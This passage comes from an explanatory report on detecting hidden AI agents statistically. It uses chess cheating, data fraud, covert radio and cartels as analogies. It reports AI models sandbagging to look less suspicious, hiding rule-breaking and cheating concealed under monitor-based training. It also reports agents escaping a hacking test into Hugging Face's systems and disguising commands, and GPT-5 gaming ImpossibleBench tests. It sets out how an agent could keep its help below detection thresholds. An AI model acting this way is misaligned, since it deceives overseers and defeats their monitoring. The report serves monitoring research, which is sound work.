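| Surveys | Too many correct state capitals, too many optional answers | Answers of similar length, opinions too typical of the persona | Pasted text, reCAPTCHA, a hidden instruction |
| Reddit | High success rate, which nobody acted on | None reported | The researchers' own disclosure |

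Uniformity was most useful as a sign of AI in surveys, probably because one model was supplying opinions for many supposedly different people. A forger of clinical data can avoid uniformity by drawing random numbers, but the numbers must still fit together and match the ordinary facts of hospital life. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made most of their mistakes there.

Quality and uniformity were also much easier to see in groups than in individuals. A sample of only AI respondents looks odd, and so do the combined results of the Zurich accounts, but someone watching a real survey or forum doesn't know which respondents or accounts belong together. A reviewer can, however, find pasted text and weekend operations in a single response or dataset.

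## How often would such tests accuse the innocent?

Anyone who monitors thousands of players, survey respondents or computer systems will get some alarms by chance. The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate and the test's power as well as on its false positive rate:

share of true alarms = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

If 1% of 10,000 cases contain a hidden intervention, a test with 80% power and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 catches 80 of the 100 real ones. It also flags about ten of the 9,900 honest cases, so 89% of its alarms are true. If only one case in 10,000 is real, the test has an 80% chance of catching it but still flags about ten honest cases, so on average about 7% of its alarms are true.

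Regan (2017), in *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess*, gave FIDE's Ethics Commission a medical version of the same problem. One person in 10,000 has a certain cancer, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test should flag the one who has the cancer and ten who don't, so someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 11 chance of having it.

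This arithmetic applies to AI agents too, but nobody has measured how often hidden interventions occur. Rates of cheating on AI evaluations can't be used instead, because they come from tasks evaluators chose and agents they already knew about. A monitor can only calculate the share of accusations that would be false under several plausible base rates and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them. Most of the evidence on how false accusations arise in practice comes from chess, so it applies to AI agents by analogy.

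### When the null model is slightly wrong

A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to a z-score of 3.09, if the null model is right. Suppose honest results actually spread 20% more widely than the model assumes. A result that the model places 3.09 standard deviations from the average is then only 2.58 real ones away, and honest cases get that far about once in 200 tries. False alarms rise fivefold. If power stays at 80%, the shares of true alarms fall like this:

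| Base rate | Model has the right spread | Real spread is 20% wider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 89% | 62% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 2% |

Errors of this size are realistic. Regan routinely reduces his z-scores by 10–15%, which is equivalent to widening the model's spread by 11–18%. Other null models have also been wrong, including those applied to rounded averages in Carlisle's trial tables, to funds that hold rarely traded assets, and to the honest runs that METR's score check flagged.

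Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Under the model, one honest case in 3.5 million reaches a z-score of 5. If the real spread is 20% wider than the model assumes, about one in 65,000 does, which is 54 times as many. More extreme odds also depend more heavily on a part of the curve that nobody has been able to observe.

A monitor can check the false positive rate by running the test on cases that are almost certainly honest. Regan ran 10,000 trials at each of many rating levels, and each trial used nine real games picked at random. If the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000, 10,000 trials should produce about ten alarms, which is enough to check it. They can't check a rate of 1 in 3.5 million, because they should produce no alarms even if the true rate is ten times higher. The trials also reuse the same few hundred or few thousand games at each level, so they contain less information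 than 10,000 independent trials would.

Counting real performances works for moderately rare results. Sebastian Feller, the French grandmaster whose accomplice confessed, matched the engine on 71% of his moves at a Paris tournament in 2010. Regan's model gave odds of 1 in 1,733 for his moves. In Regan's collection of more than 5,000 performances at open tournaments, nobody else had exceeded 70%.

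A larger check of old games had a more worrying result, though its meaning is disputed. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an article by an economics consultancy, describes a 2015 study by David Barnes and Julio Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. The study found that Regan's system would still have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. At the threshold Oxera gives, 4.5, chance should produce an alarm about once in 300,000 tries. Even if both players in every game counted as separate tries, the expected number of alarms would be less than one.

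Regan replies that the study seems to have misunderstood his procedure. As he reads it, the researchers turned a player's rank in a list into a z-score, which is a mistake because "someone has to be #1." If he is right, the 92 cases are weak evidence of his full test's error rate. They do show how a company could wrongly suspect a team if it ranked its teams by how good their results looked and then investigated whichever came top.

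### Odds against chance are not odds of guilt

In his 2024 slides, Regan considers a player with a z-score of 3.54, which an honest player reaches about once in 5,000 tries. Because cheating is rare, the odds that this player cheated are lower than 5,000 to 1. The table uses Regan's estimates of how common cheating is and assumes, in the accuser's favour, that every cheat scores at least this high.

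| Setting | Share of players who cheat | Probability that the player cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| In person | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| Online | 1 in 200 | 96% |
| Online | 1 in 50 | 99% |

If only half of cheats score this high, the in-person figures fall to 20% and 33%.

The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence, given innocence, with the probability of innocence, given the evidence. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) compares cheating accusations in chess to the case of Sally Clark, a British solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two children. The prosecution put the probability of two natural deaths at 1 in 73 million by treating the deaths as independent, although whatever caused one might also have made the other more likely. Even with a correct figure, the court would have needed to compare it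 with the probability that a mother murders both her children, which is also tiny.

### Searching many people, periods and measures

Regan uses what he calls Littlewood's law to illustrate the effect of a large search. If 1,000 people play in FIDE tournaments every week, one of them will typically have a 1 in 1,000 result, and suspicious opponents with chess engines will notice. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.

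More players produce more false alarms, but each alarm is just as believable. Regan counts about 35,000 tournament performances a year, of which about seven honest ones should reach a z-score of 3.54. If cheats account for between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 performances, there should be between 3.5 and seven real cases. The probability that a flagged player cheated is therefore between 33% and 50%, as in the table. Doubling the number of players would double both counts and leave that probability unchanged. Using a low base rate and then discounting the evidence again for the number of players therefore counts the same thing twice.

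Searching many measures or periods within each case does make each alarm weaker evidence, because it gives every honest case more chances to look odd. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of each system and tests each one monthly at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If the 240 tests a year are independent, an honest system has a 21% chance of setting off at least one alarm that year. If the company has 10,000 systems and 1% of them are real cases, it would flag more than 2,100 honest ones. Even if the tests caught every real case, fewer than 5% of the flagged systems would be real cases.

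The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false positive rate by the number of tests. To keep the yearly rate for each system at 1 in 1,000, the company would run each of the 240 tests at 1 in 240,000, which raises the threshold from 3.09 to 4.46. But if a hidden intervention shows up in only one of the tests, and the original threshold would catch it 80% of the time, the higher threshold would catch it only 30% of the time.

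Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less severe correction in 1995, which limits the share of alarms that are false. Their method sorts the p-values of all m cases from smallest to largest. For a limit of 10%, it flags the first k cases, where k is the largest rank whose p-value is at most 0.1 × k/m. If the cases are independent, false alarms will make up at most 10% of the flagged cases on average. The method suits a screen because the cutoff adjusts to how many cases look odd. In a search of 10,000 cases, a single odd one needs a p-value of at most 1 in 100,000, but if 80 look odd, the cutoff relaxes to 1 in 1,250.

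Checking the same case repeatedly as data arrive also raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run after each of ten equal batches of data, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Turk and Polson avoid this problem with their running product of evidence, which an organiser can check after every game. To keep the chance of any false accusation among 1,000 honest players at 1%, the organiser would have to raise the alarm level from 100 to 100,000. At the growth rate in their simulation, catching a heavily assisted player would then take about 37 games instead of 15.

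All these corrections require an accurate count of the tests. An investigator who chooses a test after noticing something strange cannot provide one, as Hennig objected in the Förster case. It is safest to use the old data only to choose the test, and then to run that test once on new results.

### Nakamura's winning streak

In November 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik hinted on his Chess.com blog that Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated on the site. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 games with three minutes per player, and Kramnik considered the streak too improbable. Chess.com said it had produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

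Maharaj and colleagues calculated how improbable the streak was. Nakamura's rating was 3300, about 366 points above his opponents' average. The Elo formula turns that gap into odds of 10^(366/400), or about 8.2 to 1, which they treat as an 89.16% chance of winning each game. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then

46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 2.9%

For the base rate, they used a remark by another former world champion, Viswanathan Anand, that about 1 in 10,000 online players cheats. They also assumed that a cheater would certainly produce such a streak. The odds of innocence are then about 10,000 × 0.0286, or 286 to 1, which is a probability of 99.65%. With a base rate of 1 in 500, the probability of innocence is 93.5%.

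Regan's estimates for online chess, 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, would reduce it to 85% and 58%. But those estimates cover online players in general, and Maharaj and colleagues argue that the best players cheat less because they have more reputation to lose.

The 2.9% is probably too high. The Elo formula predicts a player's average score, in which a draw counts as half a point, so it overstates the chance of winning outright. If 5% of such games end in draws, the probability of scoring at least 45.5 is about 0.5%. That lowers the probability of innocence to 98% with Anand's base rate and 72% with a base rate of 1 in 500. But opponents who have just lost may get frustrated and play worse, which would make long streaks more likely than the formula implies.

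How Kramnik chose those 46 games matters more than any of this. Nakamura objected that Kramnik had cherry-picked them from more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues call this a fallacy because it violates the likelihood principle, which implies that the rule for when to stop collecting data shouldn't affect what we infer from the data. That seems to misuse the principle, because picking the most striking run from a long record is different from deciding when to stop recording. The principle would also require using the rest of the games.

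A record of 3,500 games contains 76 separate runs of 46 games. If Nakamura's opponents were always about this much weaker, the chance that he would produce at least one such streak without cheating is 89% using the 2.9% figure, or 32% using 0.5%. Both results are too low because a streak can start at any game. Even with these low estimates and Regan's highest base rate of 1 in 50, the probability of innocence is 98% and 94%, respectively. The streak is therefore very weak evidence of cheating.

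### A baseline that keeps moving

A null model for chess can stay useful for years because most players improve slowly. AI agents are more like young players whose skill rises faster than their ratings. There is direct evidence of how fast agents improve, although it comes from openly released models rather than hidden ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, scores 155.1, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.7. Based on the published margins of error, and assuming they are independent, the gap is about three standard errors, so a monitor who used the December model as the baseline would have seen a z-score of about 3 in less than five months without any hidden intervention.

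A software team that openly uses an AI coding tool could mistake an upgrade for secret help, because its nightly check may start passing more often when the supplier installs a better model. The team could build the expected improvement into the null model, but the rate of improvement also changes. Models that don't reason through a problem before answering improved by only 6 points a year, and a forecast that extended that rate from September 2024 would have been about 14 points too low by June 2026.

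A general index is also a poor guide to how well a model will do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A team therefore can't simply convert index points into an expected number of passed checks.

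Recalculating the baseline from recent results keeps it current, but the new baseline can include a hidden agent's help, as in Helm and colleagues' control charts. It is safer to compare the team with similar teams that use the same model at the same time. An upgrade should help all of them, so a jump in one team's results would stand out. But teams that use the same tools from the same supplier are also the most likely to share a hidden agent.

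### Proved and believed ceilings

A ceiling gets around moving baselines only if it has been proved, because then it holds however good the tools become. In October 2026, several ceilings that had been believed but not proved turned out to be wrong.

One of them concerned multiplication. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that a computer could multiply two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021), in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, found an algorithm that does it. Experts widely believed that nothing could do better, according to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, but nobody had proved it. Then OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes about

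n × (log n)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε = 2⁻¹⁸²

Harvey remarked that most of the other results OpenAI released that day "were at least supposed to be true. This one was not."

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two more surprises from the same release. One is a similar improvement for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The barrier there had been n log n since the 1960s. The other answers a quantum computing question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

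The saving in multiplication is far too small for any check on running times to detect. Leaving constants aside, it changes the number of steps by less than one part in 10⁵⁴ even for numbers with 2⁶⁴ bits. But a reviewer who treated n log n as the theoretical limit would have dismissed a correct algorithm as an error or a fabrication.

For the Fourier transform, OpenAI has since replaced the limit people believed in with a proved one. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result covers linear circuits, where each step is a weighted sum of two earlier values. Such a circuit needs about n√(log n) steps, and the proof has passed a computer check. In Maier's example of a million samples, replacing log n with its square root cuts the multiplier from about 20 to about 4.5, so the real limit could be more than four times lower than the old one, before constants.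 A linear circuit that appeared to beat the proved limit would have to contain a mistake or a trick.

Even a proved limit on speed holds only under its assumptions. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n steps are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1 in absolute value. His theorem is still true, so the new circuits must use larger constants. The new theorem counts only the weighted sums and ignores the time spent moving data, so it can't set an exact minimum running time for a real program.

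A result that exceeds a supposed limit is still worth investigating, because most beliefs about such limits are probably right. The investigation is unusually fair to the accused in mathematics, where a reviewer can check an argument without trusting whoever produced it. Harvey spent two weeks doing this, questioning an AI model about the proof until he understood parts of it. A factory or laboratory that reports a record yield can't offer a proof, so the reviewer has to examine how it got the result.

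### Inspection and punishment

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens next. Reading an agent's logs might take a few hours, so it could be worthwhile even if only one alarm in ten is real. A dismissal or a ban needs much stronger evidence, such as the 99% confidence that FIDE treats as its minimum. With 80% power, the formula at the start of this section gives the highest false positive rate that meets each standard:

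| Base rate | To inspect, if 1 alarm in 10 must be real | To punish, if 99 in 100 must be real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The standard for inspection is easy to meet. Regan says his own screen is meant to choose a group of lambs such that "if there is a wolf then the wolf is likely in that set." The number of inspections an organisation can carry out may be the tighter limit. At a base rate of 1 in 100, the most lenient test in the table would flag about 800 of 10,000 cases, and 80 of those would be real interventions. An organisation that can't inspect 800 cases needs a stricter test, which will miss more interventions.

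The standard for punishment is much harder to meet when interventions are rare. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1.2 million corresponds to a z-score of about 4.8. If the real spread is 20% wider than the model assumes, about 1 in 31,000 honest cases will reach that score, and the share of alarms that are true drops from 99% to about 71%. Confirming the 1 in 1.2 million rate would require testing millions of honest cases, so that rate is a weak basis for punishing anyone.

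A second kind of evidence is a more reliable way to reach 99%. In the example with one real case in 10,000, an alarm leaves the odds of a hidden intervention at 0.08 to 1. Suppose an independent check also has 80% power and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. If it agrees, it multiplies the odds by 800, to 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. But the second check must fail for different reasons than the first. Another statistical test with the same outdated baseline would probably repeat the first one's error, while a log of the agent's commands would not.

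Regan used similar reasoning to defend FIDE's earlier threshold of 2.75 for cases with physical or behavioural evidence. He supposed that such evidence might put the probability of cheating at 30% before anyone looked at the moves. A score of 2.75, which honest players reach about three times in 1,000, would then raise it to about 99%. He also warned that some supposedly incriminating behaviour is common, since quite a few players might carry a phone or keep going out to smoke. Evidence this common would justify a much lower starting probability.

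When testing for a hidden AI agent, a false positive rate of around 1 in 1,000 per case, after correcting for all the searches, seems tolerable for opening an inspection. Where inspections take little effort and interventions are fairly common, even 1 in 20 could be reasonable. When interventions are rare, a monitor can't realistically verify a false positive rate low enough to justify a penalty by itself. A penalty should also require evidence of what the agent did, particularly if it would fall on a person, such as an engineer whose work has honestly improved. The inspection should stay private, because public suspicion can damage someone's reputation before anyone has checked it.

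## Can an agent that knows the test stay under it?

An agent that expects someone to check its results can make them look more ordinary, and there is a little direct evidence of AI models doing this. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where the model used leaked answers to produce unfairly accurate work, then submitted a worse version "so as to appear less suspicious". According to *Section 4a*, another page of the same summary, earlier versions broke a rule and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. In some of these, the model reasoned that its answer shouldn't be "too accurate". The rate includes only concealment that Anthropic found.

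An agent that holds back in this way gives up some of what it could have gained. The rest of the evidence on how much it gives up comes mostly from mathematics, chess programs, factories and cartels, so it applies to hidden AI agents by analogy.

### The square-root limit

Suppose an agent raises each of n independent results by d standard deviations. The total rises by n × d, while the standard deviation of the total is only √n. The z-score is therefore, on average,

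z = (n × d) / √n = d√n

To keep this below 3, the agent has to keep d below 3/√n. The table gives all amounts in standard deviations of a single result.

| Number of results | Most help per result | Most help in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 3,000 |

With 100 times as many results, the agent can give ten times as much help in total, but only a tenth as much per result. For example, the nightly check that passes 90% of the time should fail ten times in 100 runs, and the agent can repair nine of those failures before the average z-score reaches 3. Over 10,000 runs, the check should fail about 1,000 times, and the agent can repair only 90 of those failures, so the software is hardly more reliable than before.

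A cautious agent has to stay well below these amounts. If the average z-score is 3, the actual score will exceed 3 by chance half the time. To keep the chance of an alarm to 5%, the agent must aim for an average of about 1.36, which cuts its help by more than half.

### A limit that applies to every test

The monitor can't escape this trade-off by inventing a cleverer test for the same data. The reason involves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence a result provides, on average, for telling two explanations apart. Each possible result has a ratio, which is its probability without help divided by its probability with help. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when there is no help. If help doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

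For results that follow a bell curve, raising the average by d standard deviations gives a divergence of d²/2 per result. The divergences of independent results add, so n results give a total of n × d²/2. If the agent halves its help, each result provides a quarter as much evidence, so the monitor needs four times as many results. The first two rows of the table both have a total divergence of 4.5.

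Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use a standard inequality that turns the divergence into a limit on any test's errors:

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(total divergence / 2)

The miss rate is 1 minus the power, so with random guessing the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to 1. If the agent keeps the average z-score at 0.2, the total divergence is 0.02 and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.9. Even the best test then has a power at most ten percentage points above its false positive rate. At a z-score of 3 the inequality is too loose to be useful, but if the results follow a bell curve and the help is steady, a test on the average is the most powerful one.

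Bash and colleagues studied how a sender can radio a friend in secret while a warden listens for any transmission. They proved that the amount of information the sender can hide grows only as the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. A sender who tries to beat that rate will eventually either alert the warden or send messages that the friend can't read reliably. A sender who doesn't know roughly how noisy the warden's channel is has to send even less. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know how much the monitor expects results to vary would have to hold back further.

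### When an agent can hide more

The calculation assumes that the monitor knows the honest average exactly. Suppose the software team instead estimated its 90% pass rate from 400 earlier runs. That estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and collecting more data later wouldn't reduce it. Over the next 10,000 runs, the agent could repair about 460 failures instead of 90 before the average z-score reached 3. It could keep repairing about 45% of failures indefinitely, so its total help would grow in proportion to n rather than the square root of n. The agent could repair even more if the baseline drifted or the team kept recalculating it.

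The limit also assumes that help changes the distribution of the results. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves a square-root law for a broad class of channels, but only if the sender can't imitate silence by mixing different signals. An agent might be able to do the equivalent by sending a laboratory's best batches to one customer and its worst to another. The distribution of scores across all the batches would not change, so the divergence would be zero however long this went on. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives another exception, in which a sender can keep up a steady rate by hiding messages in the timing of items in a queue.

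Finally, the monitor has to add up the evidence. Suppose it checks each result separately and raises an alarm if one is more than three standard deviations above average. Honest results do this about 13 or 14 times in 10,000. If an agent adds 0.3 standard deviations to each of 10,000 results, the monitor will raise about 35 alarms, and someone who reviews each alarm separately may notice nothing. The z-score for the sum of all 10,000 results would be 30.

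Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that most earlier research on attacks against industrial equipment had used tests that check each measurement separately. They compared these with tests that add up small deviations over time. In a working water-treatment plant, they kept an acid pump running while it reported being off. Only the test that added up deviations detected this.

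Urbina and colleagues also rate tests differently. They assume that the attacker always stays undetected, and measure how much damage the attacker can still do at a given rate of false alarms. The usual method is to count how many attacks a test catches, but it is easy to invent attacks that any test will catch. Tests that keep a running total did better by the new measure. It would also suit a hidden agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent being careless.

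### A few moves at the right time

The square-root limit applies to help as it appears in the data, but the benefit to the agent may be much larger. In chess, for example, a single move can decide a game. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, the computer scientist Daniel Keren measured how much a player gains from a strictly limited number of engine moves.

Both players were copies of the chess engine Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, about the level of a human past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, could choose a few of White's moves. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and each average score came from a million games. Keren compared using the stronger engine at random times with two better methods. One used its move whenever that improved White's position by more than a fixed amount, and the other also checked whether waiting would be better.

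| Engine moves allowed per game | Random timing | Fixed amount | Considers waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | Not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | Not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | Not tested | Not tested |

White averaged 0.515 without help, and one random engine move did not improve that average. One well-timed engine move raised it by 0.19, equivalent to about 140 Elo points. The 0.19 increase is about 14 times the gain per move from five random engine moves.

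People would probably gain less, because they more often waste a good position. Keren compared the engines with human players of similar strength on the website Lichess and found that the humans scored about 0.08 lower from equally good positions. He estimates that one well-timed move would give a human an average score of about 0.63. He calls this conservative, but it may still be too high, because the gap at move 30 was 0.17. From positions with an expected score of 0.75 at that point, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64.

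Keren didn't run a detector on these games, but a rough calculation suggests that one move per game would be hard to detect by counting matches with the engine. Suppose each game provides 25 positions, an honest player of this strength matches the engine on 41% of them, and cheating adds one match per game. Over nine games, this raises the z-score by about 1.2. Reaching FIDE's in-person threshold of 5.00 would take about 150 games, even before Regan's usual reduction. A test that gave more weight to moves the player would probably have missed could detect the cheating in fewer games.

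The z-score still grows with the square root of the number of games, so the test may eventually catch someone who cheats once in every game for years, but it is unlikely to catch someone who only needs to win one important game. Turk and Polson's simulated monitor rarely caught lightly assisted players, and they warn that the absence of an alarm is "emphatically not evidence of innocence".

### How penalties can favour concealment

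An agent can also learn to avoid a test without knowing it exists. Developers train many agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and may withhold the reward when a monitor detects cheating. Cheating that the monitor misses still earns the reward, so training can make that kind of cheating more common.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models when an agent would hide its cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a way the monitor detects less often. Hiding has a drawback, such as extra effort. Concealed cheating beats open cheating whenever the lower chance of detection outweighs that drawback.

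For example, suppose completing a task earns 1, cheating costs 0.05, and hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. The average payoffs are then:

open cheating: 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05

concealed cheating: 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60

If the effort of honest work on a solvable task lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, to 0.7, an agent that is sure it can solve the task does best by working honestly. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing and concealed cheating does better. With these numbers, the agent should switch to concealed cheating once it thinks the task has more than about a 14% chance of being impossible. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating on impossible tasks to make it unprofitable.

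The same thing could happen with a test for results that are too good. If developers withheld rewards from suspiciously high scores, training would favour agents that cheated but kept their scores believable. The developers would see fewer alarms, just as they would if the agents had stopped cheating.

Experiments on AI models give the argument some support. Hochberg describes one in which a model was penalized when a second model read its written reasoning and flagged cheating. After long training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention. In another experiment, models trained against a relatively inaccurate lie detector deceived in more than 85% of their responses, while those trained against a more accurate detector responded honestly.

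But penalties don't always make things worse. Hochberg reanalysed published data from training runs in which models could pass a visible programming test without solving the whole problem. The penalty depended on a probe, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Models passed the visible test at least 30 percentage points more often than the full set of tests in 72% of runs without a penalty, 53% with a weak one, 34% with a medium one and 14% with the strongest. His model's prediction about the tasks on which agents should hide their cheating is also untested on real AI models.

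Agents can hide their actions even when training hasn't taught them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hochberg reports that the agents wrongly believed the scoring system would check their transcripts, and that they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI said none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its own monitors use.

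### A second detector kept out of training

Hochberg recommends a second monitor that developers never use to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain concealed cheating. The training monitor catches 30% of these and the second monitor catches 70%, so they flag 3% and 7% of runs. If the agent had stopped cheating, both would flag none. The gap is

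(0.70 − 0.30) × 10% = 4 percentage points

Comparing the two monitors only works if the second is better at catching concealed cheating. If the agent's methods fool both equally, the monitors will agree even though the agent is still cheating. They can also disagree about honest work if one raises more false alarms, so developers need to measure both monitors' error rates on known cases. An agent that recognises when someone is checking it could defeat the comparison altogether.

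In the training data, a second check caught some cases that the first had missed, but not all of them. The probe gave the trained model a low score for deception in 119 of the 266 runs with a penalty. Hochberg then applied the probe to the original, untrained model as it processed the same text. This flagged 52 of the 119 runs, and in 42 of those the trained model had passed the visible test over ten percentage points more often than the full set of tests. The gap also exceeded ten points in 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks, and only the additional programming tests exposed those. The second score came from the same probe, so it was far from an independent monitor.

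Developers can also remove the incentive to hide. In Hochberg's model, an agent never gains from concealment if cheating brings no reward even when undetected, for instance because developers have fixed the flaw that made it possible. Rewarding agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible can also help, but developers then have to check some of the reports.

### Do the tests catch only the careless?

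A test exposed two psychologists because their standard deviations were too alike. The economist Chris Blattman worried that anyone who understood the test could invent better data. He suggested that people who fake data may be too lazy to do so, which matched his experience with students, but admitted that he probably catches only the lazy ones. We therefore can't judge from known frauds how well a test works against a careful opponent. AI may also make careful faking much easier, since detailed instructions were enough to remove most of the warning signs from GPT-4o's invented medical data.

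The opposing view is that a test can be useful even if nobody fails it, because staying under it limits what a cheat can gain. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) derives such a limit for an intruder who replaces the commands sent to a machine. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how quickly evidence of the attack can build up, then calculates how far the intruder can distort the controller's estimate of what the machine is doing. The limit holds for every possible test but assumes that the machine follows a known mathematical model.

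In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion about companies that secretly agree on their bids for public contracts. They study tests that honest companies almost always pass, whatever their competitors do. In their model, a cartel that survives such a test has learned to pass it, so the test almost never raises an alarm. But the bids the cartel must make to pass can be less profitable. In one example with two companies, a test for bids that are too close together makes the cartel collapse, provided the companies don't value future profits too highly.

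A badly chosen test can help a cartel. Suppose the authorities investigate every company in a market whenever the winning price suddenly changes. A cartel member that undercuts the others would trigger an investigation of itself, so the test discourages members from breaking the agreement. Ortner and colleagues show that this can sustain high prices that would otherwise be impossible. This problem doesn't arise if honest companies pass the test regardless of what others do, because any member can then leave the cartel without fear of failing.

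Avoiding one test may also leave a trace that another can detect. In about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found signs of collusion, the winning bid was rarely very close to the next one. A cartel avoiding a test for similar bids would produce this pattern. The pattern is also suspicious in itself, because a company that regularly wins by a clear margin could bid slightly higher and still win. Ortner and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and mention another possible explanation, that someone was coordinating the bids. An agent that held its scores just below an alarm level might similarly leave too many scores there and too few above it.

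Both views can be right, depending on how the agent benefits. If it needs many small improvements to a measured result, and the monitor has a reliable baseline, even a test that raises no alarm limits how much the agent could be changing the results. Suppose the nightly check passes 9,000 times in 10,000 runs, and the team knows the honest rate is 90%. The team can then rule out, with 95% confidence, an agent that steadily repairs more than about 5% of failures.

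If an agent can achieve its goal with one act, collecting more results makes this kind of test worse at detecting that act. Hiding a single failure the night before the team releases its program adds 0.47 to the z-score for fifty nights, but only 0.03 to the z-score for 10,000 runs. The test can therefore put a tight limit on how many failures the agent has hidden and still miss a single important one.

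## How can a system be set up so that hidden help shows?

An agent can hide more help when the monitor has only a rough estimate of what honest results look like. A monitor who controls the system can change it so that the honest result can be worked out from the design. Hardware limits provide this kind of reference for running times, but most work has no such limit.

Researchers have tried three of the designs below on AI models: impossible tasks, planted answers and noise injection. Secret probe signals come from industrial control, so they apply to AI agents by analogy. The argument for random withdrawal rests mostly on arithmetic, though there is also a little direct evidence about what happens when agents lose access.

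### Impossible tasks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 had to return 3. In the other, they kept the correct test and added a second that required a different answer for the same input. They told the agents to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys will fail the task, so an honest agent's pass rate should be zero.

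GPT-5, then one of the leading models, passed 76% of 349 tasks from real software projects when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer. The wording of the instructions also affected the results. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 1% under the strict instructions but 92% under looser ones. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

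The design exposed cheating that was hard to see in the transcripts. AI monitors recognised cheating in only 42–65% of the transcripts from agents that had passed the larger tasks.

A pass is incriminating only if the contradiction is real. An AI model wrote the altered tests. For the larger tasks, Zhong and colleagues had to discard 8.8% of the one-answer changes and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because the original correct solution or the untouched program passed them. They couldn't check the short problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

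Some faulty tests may have survived. One of the researchers' published examples requires the same error message to match two different names, and a message that mentioned both would pass. When the researchers hid the tests from the agents, almost no agents passed. Most of the few that did seemed to have written unusually accommodating code, which looks more like caution than cheating.

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) used the same idea to test 44 versions of AI models from six developers. Each version attempted 20 small programming tasks three times, under different amounts of pressure. Four of the five tests in each task were correct, and the fifth contradicted the instructions. In one task, the agent had to write a function that recognises palindromes, but the fifth test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

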